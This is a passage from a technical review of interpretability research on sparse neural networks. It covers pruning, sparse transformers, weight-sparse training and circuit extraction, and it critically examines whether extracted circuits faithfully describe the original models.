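The table also gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words).

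| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | – |
| | 30%, by size | 333 | 52% |
| | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 67% |
| | 60%, by size | Over 1,000,000 | 1% |
| | 60%, Wanda | 110,751 | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | – |
| | 30%, by size | 2,359 | 21% |
| | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 18 | – |
| | 50%, by size | 2,583 | 51% |
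| | 50%, Wanda | 53 | 71% |

Rare features survived pruning much better than common ones. When pruning by size removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. This pattern was strong in 15 of 17 comparisons. Borobia and colleagues concluded that pruning acts as a kind of feature selection, destroying generic features and keeping specialised ones.

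### Two reasons for doubt

Many of these models barely worked after pruning. A perplexity over a million is worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Even Gemma 3 with 30% of its weights removed predicted text five to thirteen times worse than before, so we can learn little from its surviving features about pruned models that anyone would use. The main exception is Llama with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda, whose perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. In that model, 96% of the rarest features and 57% of the most common ones survived.

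Feature survival also didn't track performance. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently outperformed pruning by size, but at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity it damaged Gemma 3's predictions more while preserving more of its features.

A more serious problem is that, in the same experiment, two autoencoders trained on one unchanged model from different random starting weights, or seeds, shared only 1–4% of their features. Autoencoders for a model and its lightly pruned version shared 50–80%. A pruned model is unlikely to resemble the original far more than the original resembles itself, yet Borobia and colleagues took this gap as proof that they were measuring real effects of pruning.

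Their comparisons across models all used seed 0, which suggests a simpler explanation. If both autoencoders started with the same random directions and training moved those directions only slightly, they would still match after training, whatever the models had in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that directions stay close to their starting values, although they used other settings and mostly other models.

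This could also explain why rare features survived. A feature that is rarely active gets fewer updates, so its direction should stay closer to its starting point in both autoencoders. Borobia and colleagues could test this by using different seeds before and after pruning, or by measuring how far each direction moved.

Some of their evidence avoids this problem. They also applied an existing autoencoder for the original Gemma 3 to the pruned versions. The variance it left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, so the old directions still described the pruned model's activations well. But that model had a perplexity of 34,020, so a good reconstruction evidently doesn't mean that the network still predicts text well.

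### Survival and causal effect

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the models' predictions. They removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The two groups had almost the same effect. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The gap was no more than 1.2% in any model.

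The study concluded that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance. But the measured effects of removing single features are suspiciously similar, and large given that only 64 of 9,216 features are active at a time. To remove a feature, the study replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, leaving that feature out. If it compared the result with the untouched model, most of the change may have come from the reconstruction rather than the missing feature. Comparing the result with a reconstruction that keeps every feature would isolate the missing feature's effect.

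None of these experiments measured whether single units became less polysemantic, so they don't directly test what superposition predicts for pruning.

### Eight active units at a time

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many units could be active during training, instead of pruning a finished model. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. For every token, each layer calculates the outputs of 8,192 units, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to zero.

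Bricken and colleagues tried an extreme form of sparsity in 2023, with only one unit active at a time, and still got polysemantic units. They explained why using a network with a single on/off unit. The network must predict the next token after four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer. If the unit responds only to A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three answers for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic unit therefore gives a lower loss, even though no two features are ever active together.

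With thousands of units and simple stories, the results were much better. For 100 random units, another language model read text that activated the unit, described what it responded to, and used the description to predict whether the unit would be active in 20 new examples:

| Network | Units per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active units | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
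| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the gain came from limiting the number of active units rather than from adding units. The test's examples were weighted towards strong responses, so it could miss a unit's other meanings if they appear only in weak responses. The ratings of softmax linear units have the same limitation.

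Readable units required a larger network, since the sparse network needed eight times as many units as the dense one to reach the same loss. But further sparsity required only a modest increase in size. Across 35 networks, the loss followed a formula in which cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many units in total to keep the loss the same.

Korznikov and colleagues then looked for the units behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping 11 units and setting all the others to zero preserved 95% of that probability, while removing those 11 cut it to a fifth. One of the 11 responded to signs of hunger. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

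They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In 14 of them, 50 units or fewer kept 95% of the probability, and the median circuit had 12 units. These were easy cases, in which the network gave one next word a probability of at least 80%. The circuits also leave out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, so they don't describe the whole calculation.

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of the sparse layers by training a dense layer with 1,024 units to imitate it. Each dense unit drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse units. One dense unit combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Compression therefore produced polysemantic units in a network trained on real language, much as expected from the toy models. Structured pruning also leaves fewer units for the same task, so it could make the remaining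 ones harder to interpret.

### Few active units or few connections

The sparse transformer activates few units for each token, but its weights are dense. Every unit has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, and many parts of the network contribute to each of its inputs. A reader can name a unit but can't tell from a diagram of its connections which earlier units it depends on. A dozen units can account for one prediction, but different predictions use different units, and there are 40,960 in all.

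Weight sparsity, by contrast, makes a unit easy to trace, but a unit with only three connections may still be active on every input and have several meanings. The hidden value with W = [1, −1], for example, is polysemantic even though it has only two incoming weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), accordingly treats training for sparse features and training for sparse weights as separate approaches. Gao and colleagues took the second approach and trained language models with almost all weights at zero.

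## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Training an ordinary network does little to separate different jobs into different units, because every unit can use thousands of connections without penalty. Gao and colleagues allowed only a fixed number of nonzero weights, so spreading one concept over many units would waste connections. They could also make their networks much wider without exceeding the limit, since almost all the extra weights were zero. Wider networks have room to give more features their own units, which should reduce superposition.

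### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each position in the list is a residual channel, and most of Gao and colleagues' models had 2,048 channels. Every layer takes some of these numbers as input and adds its results back to the list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

There are two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes one token at a time. It contains units like those in the toy networks, with incoming weights from the residual channels and outgoing weights back to them.

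An attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, each of which calculates three short lists for every token, called the query, key and value. The head multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, and a softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens' values according to these shares and adds the result to the current token's list. Each position in a query, key or value is an attention channel.

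Gao and colleagues describe circuits as nodes and edges. A node is a unit, an attention channel, or a place where a layer takes input from a residual channel or adds output to one. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A unit that takes input from one residual channel and adds its output to one therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

### Keeping only the largest weights

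The training data was Python code written by other language models. About 10 billion tokens of it were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. Training repeats three steps:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix of weights, keep the largest ones, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same share.
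3. Lower that share slightly.

The network starts dense and becomes steadily sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues kept at least four weights nonzero for each unit and attention channel, so that fewer units and channels would stop working altogether. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activation values at each type of node. This helped up to a point, but stricter limits worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. A version of Louizos and colleagues' L0 gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than keeping the largest weights did.

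The model kept one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow any other. This table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Cutting out the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to select read or write mode for opening a file, based on the file's name. Another is to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

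For each task, they looked for the smallest group of nodes that could still do it. Every node gets a mask, a number between −1 and 1. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its output stays fixed at its average over the training data. (Using the average rather than zero preserves any constant signal that later layers need, and removes only what varies with the input.) The weights of the model don't change. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

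loss on the task + c × number of nodes kept,

where c is a small constant. Like an L0 penalty, an on/off switch gives training no useful gradient, so the method borrows the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve.

Gao and colleagues then chose the number of nodes that gave a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The results depended heavily on the settings, so they ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

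A node's mask is the same for every prompt and token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. This is harder than explaining a single prediction, which is what Korznikov and colleagues did with their 11 units for "eat". Gao and colleagues' circuits also include attention.

### Smaller circuits

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuits were also necessary, since the sparse model did much worse on a task when Gao and colleagues fixed only the nodes in that task's circuit at their average activations.

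The factor of 16 probably overstates how much simpler the sparse circuits are. The masks remove nodes rather than edges, and in a dense model almost every possible connection between the surviving nodes has a nonzero weight. All of these count as edges, even if many make no difference to the answer. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better.

Making the weights sparser in a network of fixed width gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections could be arranged in more ways and each unit had fewer connections. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

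### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full:

1. In the first MLP layer, one unit has a positive output for either kind of opening mark. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's signal as its value.
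3. The query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number. The head therefore attends mostly to the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
4. A positive result favours a closing double mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

To see how this works, suppose the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark, and the key is 0 at the other 19 tokens. The opening mark's share of the attention is e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or just over 95%. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is about 0.95 or −0.95. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

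The head combines two signals, "there is a quotation mark here" and "it is a double mark", and neither would be enough alone. The circuit depends on this interaction, but people can follow it because it involves only two signals with clear meanings.

Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task. They also checked the nodes on the rest of the training data. One was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node as a good example, and some others in the circuit were less consistent.

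### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or, if it is a list inside another list, with two. The model's method has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket puts a signal into three residual channels, and a value channel in an attention head adds them up.
2. The head's queries are almost zero, so every token gets an equal share of the attention. The head's output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over all the text so far, which the model uses as a measure of depth.
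3. A second head turns this average into a yes or no. It has an attention sink, an extra score that belongs to no token and absorbs attention when the other scores are low. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the average is high, the head outputs a signal for two closing brackets.

Suppose the second head responds when the average is above 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. With two opening brackets in 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. This is why the model made mistakes on long lists, as Gao and colleagues had predicted.

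The same reasoning suggests how to cause the opposite mistake. One bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, but adding a three-token comment with an unmatched bracket raises it to 2/23, or about 0.09. When Gao and colleagues put stray brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model did close two brackets instead of one.

Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so reading a sparse model led people to a weakness in dense ones. This doesn't prove that the dense models also take an average.

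### What nobody has read

Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day, including the time spent removing unnecessary nodes that the masks had left in. The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a later head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type.

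The explanations were less certain for the harder tasks. The table also shows how many edges connect each circuit's main parts to the rest of the network, because someone starting from the weights, without knowing the task, would have to sort through all of those edges.

| Task | Edges to sort through | Gao and colleagues' view of their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | 41 | Confident |
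| Type of a variable | 100 | They believe it is right, but the circuit is only partly interpretable |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts they left out | Reasonably confident |

They think someone could find the first circuit without knowing the task, but that this would be difficult for the others.

The explanations also simplify what the model does. In the bracket circuit, for instance, Gao and colleagues left out a later attention layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal. To check this, they replaced the layer's contribution to that signal with a multiple of the earlier layer's signal. On ordinary code, this raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. The simple explanation therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the contribution's effect on the loss. Treating the query in the quotation circuit as a constant gave a similar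 figure.

Many signals also carry information in their size. The depth signal has three levels: outside any list, inside one list, and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so the model pays more attention to recent tokens. Fully understanding such a node requires knowing both when it is active and what its different values mean.

Gao and colleagues tested how much these sizes matter by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, one low and one high. Many circuits still worked, although the results were noisy. Wider networks generally did better, but networks with sparser weights did worse, even though their circuits were smaller. The sparser networks may have done worse because they have to send more information through each connection. If so, counting edges makes the sparsest networks look easier to read than they are.

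### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore looked for descriptions of a weight's role that hold across all the text a model might be given. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

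The researchers tested each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while switching the weight on everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that applied to every token would pass.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed, first on the text used to write the rule and then reliably across ten new samples:

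| Model | Same text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture. Sparsity made the share of weights with a reliable rule about six times as large. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model still had no reliable short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

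### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues' sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion with the circuits that can handle scattered ones. Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse networks could never be as efficient as chips for dense ones, because delivering each weight separately would require extra space for wiring.

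Training takes extra computation because it calculates an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that it immediately sets back to zero. Many units also stop working during training despite the four protected weights.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In their announcement, Gao and colleagues said they hoped eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, responded by asking how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than two units and two attention channels.

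Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people might need other AI systems to help interpret them. They also accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Bridges to a dense model

Since the most capable models will probably remain dense, OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connecting the two with translators they call bridges. Each attention and MLP layer has a bridge before it. One half of the bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

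Training rewards accurate translation and also tests whether either model can take over from the other partway through. For example, the dense model might process the first two layers and the sparse model the rest, using the translated activations. The final prediction should match the dense model's own. Trying every mixture of layers would take too long, so training uses only mixtures with a single switch between models.

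They tried this on two tasks, using a dense model and sparse models with four layers each. In the first, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, calculated how its value would differ if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

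In the second task, the dense model had to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". Changing the matching channel made the model more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

These tests suggest that the bridges can locate information the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model processes it with the same few connections as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues also picked both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

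### Sparse attention after training

Other researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to make existing models sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, left the weights dense and reduced the number of connections between tokens. Normally, an attention head gives at least a little weight to every earlier token. Draye and colleagues added a gate for each pair of tokens, which is open with probability

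σ(query of one token × key of the other),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Further training then minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target loss).

The number λ increases automatically when the loss rises above the target, so training focuses on accuracy. When the loss falls below the target, λ decreases and training closes more gates.

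In GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, 0.22% of the connections between tokens remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo, which has 7 billion weights, 0.44% remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

Draye and colleagues counted how many attention heads it took to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copied a string of letters. The sparse version needed nine heads, compared with 61 for the original. Across several other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

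Sparse attention also made it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and traced the effect of features for "large" on the answer "small". Five attention heads carried 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original.

This method makes it clearer which tokens affect each other, and it works on a much larger model than Gao and colleagues trained. But the MLP layers are as dense as before, so their units are no easier to trace.

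### Splitting each matrix in two

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a set of units between A and B, each of which takes a weighted sum of a few inputs and passes it to a few outputs.

Suppose four inputs each connect to the same four outputs with a weight of 1, which takes 16 weights. Adding a unit that sums the inputs and passes the total to each output gives the same result with eight weights. Most matrices don't split this neatly, so the method chooses A and B to reproduce the layer's outputs as closely as possible on a sample of text, within a fixed number of nonzero weights.

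Yan and colleagues applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, using a version of Gao and colleagues' method without the limit on activity:

| Method | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the matrices | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Splitting, then adjusting the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
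| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

The split model therefore matched the one trained from scratch while using less than 1% as much data, not counting the data used to train GPT-2. The two models' circuits were about the same size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit harmed the split model's performance but had almost no effect on the model trained from scratch, so the search had not found the parts that mattered in that model.

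Both models had 27 million nonzero weights, about 68% fewer than the original matrices had. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models were far sparser, with 99.9% of their weights at zero, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting can produce circuits as easy to read as the one for quotation marks.

Yan and colleagues also split one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and again found smaller circuits than with rival methods. They haven't yet split a whole model of that size. The same matrix can also be split in many different ways, and the units may change with the sample of text or the starting point, so two people analysing the same model could end up with different units to explain.

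### Moving a behaviour into fewer connections

Whereas splitting tries to preserve what each matrix does, Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, deliberately changes the model so that a chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections. In this method, an edge runs from one whole attention head or MLP layer to another. GPT-2 has 2,041 of these edges. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
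2. Cut the weakest 30%. The parts they led to now get the signal from a similar prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the model's outputs match the original's again.
4. Test the model on new examples. If accuracy on the task has fallen by more than five percentage points, or predictions on other text have become more than 5% worse, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

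Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. One behaviour was predicting "Mary" as the next word after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the final circuit was smaller than the one found by the best existing method that leaves the model unchanged. It was 8.1 times smaller on average and 316 times smaller at most. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the gain came from changing the model.

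This means the circuit describes the altered model. The altered model chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, so the two behave similarly on these tasks. But on a separate collection of ordinary text, the altered model's perplexity was a median of 9% higher.

Nineteen circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every possible subset of their edges. In 11 of them, removing any combination of edges made the circuit fail. The other eight had unnecessary edges, usually one to three.

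Senthil Kumar also removed edges in pairs and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each edge separately. In every circuit tested, including those with only three edges, the two amounts differed for at least one pair. Reducing a behaviour to a few connections therefore didn't make their effects independent, but it did leave few enough interactions to check one by one. The heads and layers that the edges connect also stay dense, and a single MLP layer in GPT-2 has 4.7 million weights.

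## Whether a readable circuit describes the original network

Circuit condensation deliberately changes a model, so the resulting circuit is unlikely to describe the original exactly. Gao and colleagues didn't change their models' weights when they searched for circuits, but they tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it at average values, which also produces a different network. In both cases, the circuit describes a simplified version of the model.

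### Stand-ins that match on familiar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified stand-in can agree with a model almost perfectly in ordinary tests and still mislead people about it. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, in which each closing bracket had to match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The models handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly, and got about 75% right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

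The models' first attention layer computed each bracket's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions in which its keys and queries varied most. With four directions left, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but its answers often differed on new arrangements, where the original still got almost everything right.

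The directions with the most variation seemed to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That is enough for easy sequences, but harder ones need finer distinctions that account for less of the variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a simpler example, a network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the top two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

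Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer give all its attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a person who read it would have overestimated the original.

Similar gaps appeared in models that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, so a simplified model can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another.

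These experiments removed directions rather than weights. But Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which pruning mostly harmed performance on a subset of images, and people also tended to find those images hard.

### Repeating the experiment on simple stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work with two-layer models trained on simple stories instead of code. There were three tasks:

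- continue "when mia was at the park," with "she" rather than "he"
- continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" rather than "her"
- end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop

The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, mostly held up. It held for all the sparse models on both pronoun tasks, but for only two of the three on the punctuation task, where the difference was also smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

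Drori then changed the first task into nonsense by making "is" the right continuation after a man's name and "when" the right one after a woman's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in ordinary stories would teach a model to do this. But the search, which can only remove nodes, found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a typical probability of over 95%. The real task needed about ten nodes. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, and someone who found such a circuit for a plausible task would probably have believed it.

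Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, the search had removed all the queries and keys, so the attention head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the full model, the same head attended mostly to the name, a step the circuit doesn't show.

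The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues described also spreads its attention evenly. They used it to successfully predict the complete model's errors on long lists, which would be an unlikely coincidence if pruning had created the even attention.

Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuit and the full model. One node was negative for women's names in the circuit but positive for men's names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. This can happen because a node's output depends on its inputs, and the search had frozen many of them. A label based on a node's behaviour in a pruned circuit may therefore not describe what the node does in the full model.

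The most worrying result came from the task with two people, where the correct rule is to match the sex of the first person. In every prompt Drori used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so the shortcut of choosing the opposite sex to the second person worked equally well.

| Prompt | Correct rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
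| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

When the choice was between "him" and "her", the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% for people of opposite sexes and 81% for people of the same sex, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone. Drori ran the search on this model 100 times with identical settings but different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target loss. The 77 circuits did not all follow the same rule, and many gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people were of the same sex.

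### Cancelling and amplifying

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on another method of decomposing networks offered an explanation: a large network has many nodes that matter individually but cancel one another out, so a search can reach almost any result by choosing which ones to remove.

Suppose three nodes add 2, 6 and −6 to the score for the right answer, for a total of 2. Removing the last two leaves the score at 2, so the search can produce a circuit containing only the first node. But removing only the node that adds 6 would change the score to −4, so the model does depend on it. Leaving out both nodes would be a fair simplification if they cancelled on every input, but if they cancel only on the prompts used in the search, the circuit will fail on others.

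The search can also improve a circuit by removing nodes that suppress the desired answer. In their network with eight active units, Korznikov and colleagues found that circuits of 20 units gave the predicted word, on average, 1.01 times the probability that the full network did, because some of the removed units had been suppressing it.

Normalisation can strengthen a weak signal in a similar way. Before the final prediction, a transformer divides its list of numbers by their typical size. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in favour of "she", for a total of 5, and the typical size of the numbers is 10. After division, the signal is 0.5. Now suppose the circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes, and removing everything else reduces the typical size to 1. The signal is again 0.5, so one node appears to do the work of ten. (These numbers are only for illustration, but Drori did find that pruning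 shrank the list.)

Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final scores after pruning, because its probabilities were often too high or too low. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### Stricter ways to remove parts

Drori tried to prevent the amplification by recording the divisors the full model applied to its numbers on each prompt and reusing them in the circuit. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They handled people of the same sex better in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one. The worse result surprised Drori and may have been due to an unlucky choice of settings. Fixing the divisors is sensible but evidently doesn't solve the whole problem.

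One remedy for cancellation is to remove only some of the nodes outside the circuit. After someone proposes a circuit, a second optimisation, called the adversary, searches for the removals that raise the loss most. In the example above, it would remove the node that adds 6 and keep the one that subtracts 6, which would show that the one-node circuit is incomplete. Removing nodes at random would also separate the pair half of the time. The adversary needs limits, because it could break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise on each prompt. One way to limit it is to use the same removals for a whole batch of prompts.

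Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this test into the search. They took a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. During training, they searched for pieces such that only a few are needed on any given input and the others can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination. An earlier version checked random combinations, while the new one searches for the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces were highly interpretable, and used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

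An explanation has to meet a stricter standard under this approach than under Gao and colleagues', and the approach works on an existing dense model. But the parts it identifies are pieces of matrices rather than single weights, so a person can't read them directly from the network's connections.

Causal scrubbing also tests claims about what a node means. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and must answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose someone claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's output with the output A gives for (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. It can replace C's output with the output C gives for any input. The test makes many such replacements at once, and if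 the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Replacing a node's output with values from other real inputs avoids a problem with replacing it with its average. If a node outputs only 1 or −1, equally often, its average is 0, which later layers never normally receive from it. Random replacements also preserve the node's usual variation while breaking its connection to the current input. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations can also pass the test, so passing doesn't prove that an explanation is correct.

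Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits aren't fully faithful by this standard. Even replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text hurt the circuits' performance much more than replacing them with averages. They defended averages by arguing that unnatural values should hurt a circuit far more often than they help it, and so were unlikely to make circuits look simpler than they are. The nonsense task weakens this argument, because a search can look for the unusual cases in which removing nodes helps, rather than removing them at random.

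However, Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task required about 100 nodes. Drori's experiments therefore show that this kind of search can fail badly, but not how often it failed for Gao and colleagues.

Making circuits as small as possible may make the problem more likely. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) set each removed part to whatever constant gives the lowest loss, and got smaller and more accurate circuits than with earlier methods. By Drori's reasoning, those improvements alone wouldn't show that the circuits describe the model any better.

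Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A model with few connections may still be easier to understand than a dense one, even if this search sometimes misrepresents both. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a stricter search. Other extraction methods can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines networks trained to imitate a model's layers with sparse features. In a toy model whose workings were known, these networks could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output.

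### Testing one weight in the whole model

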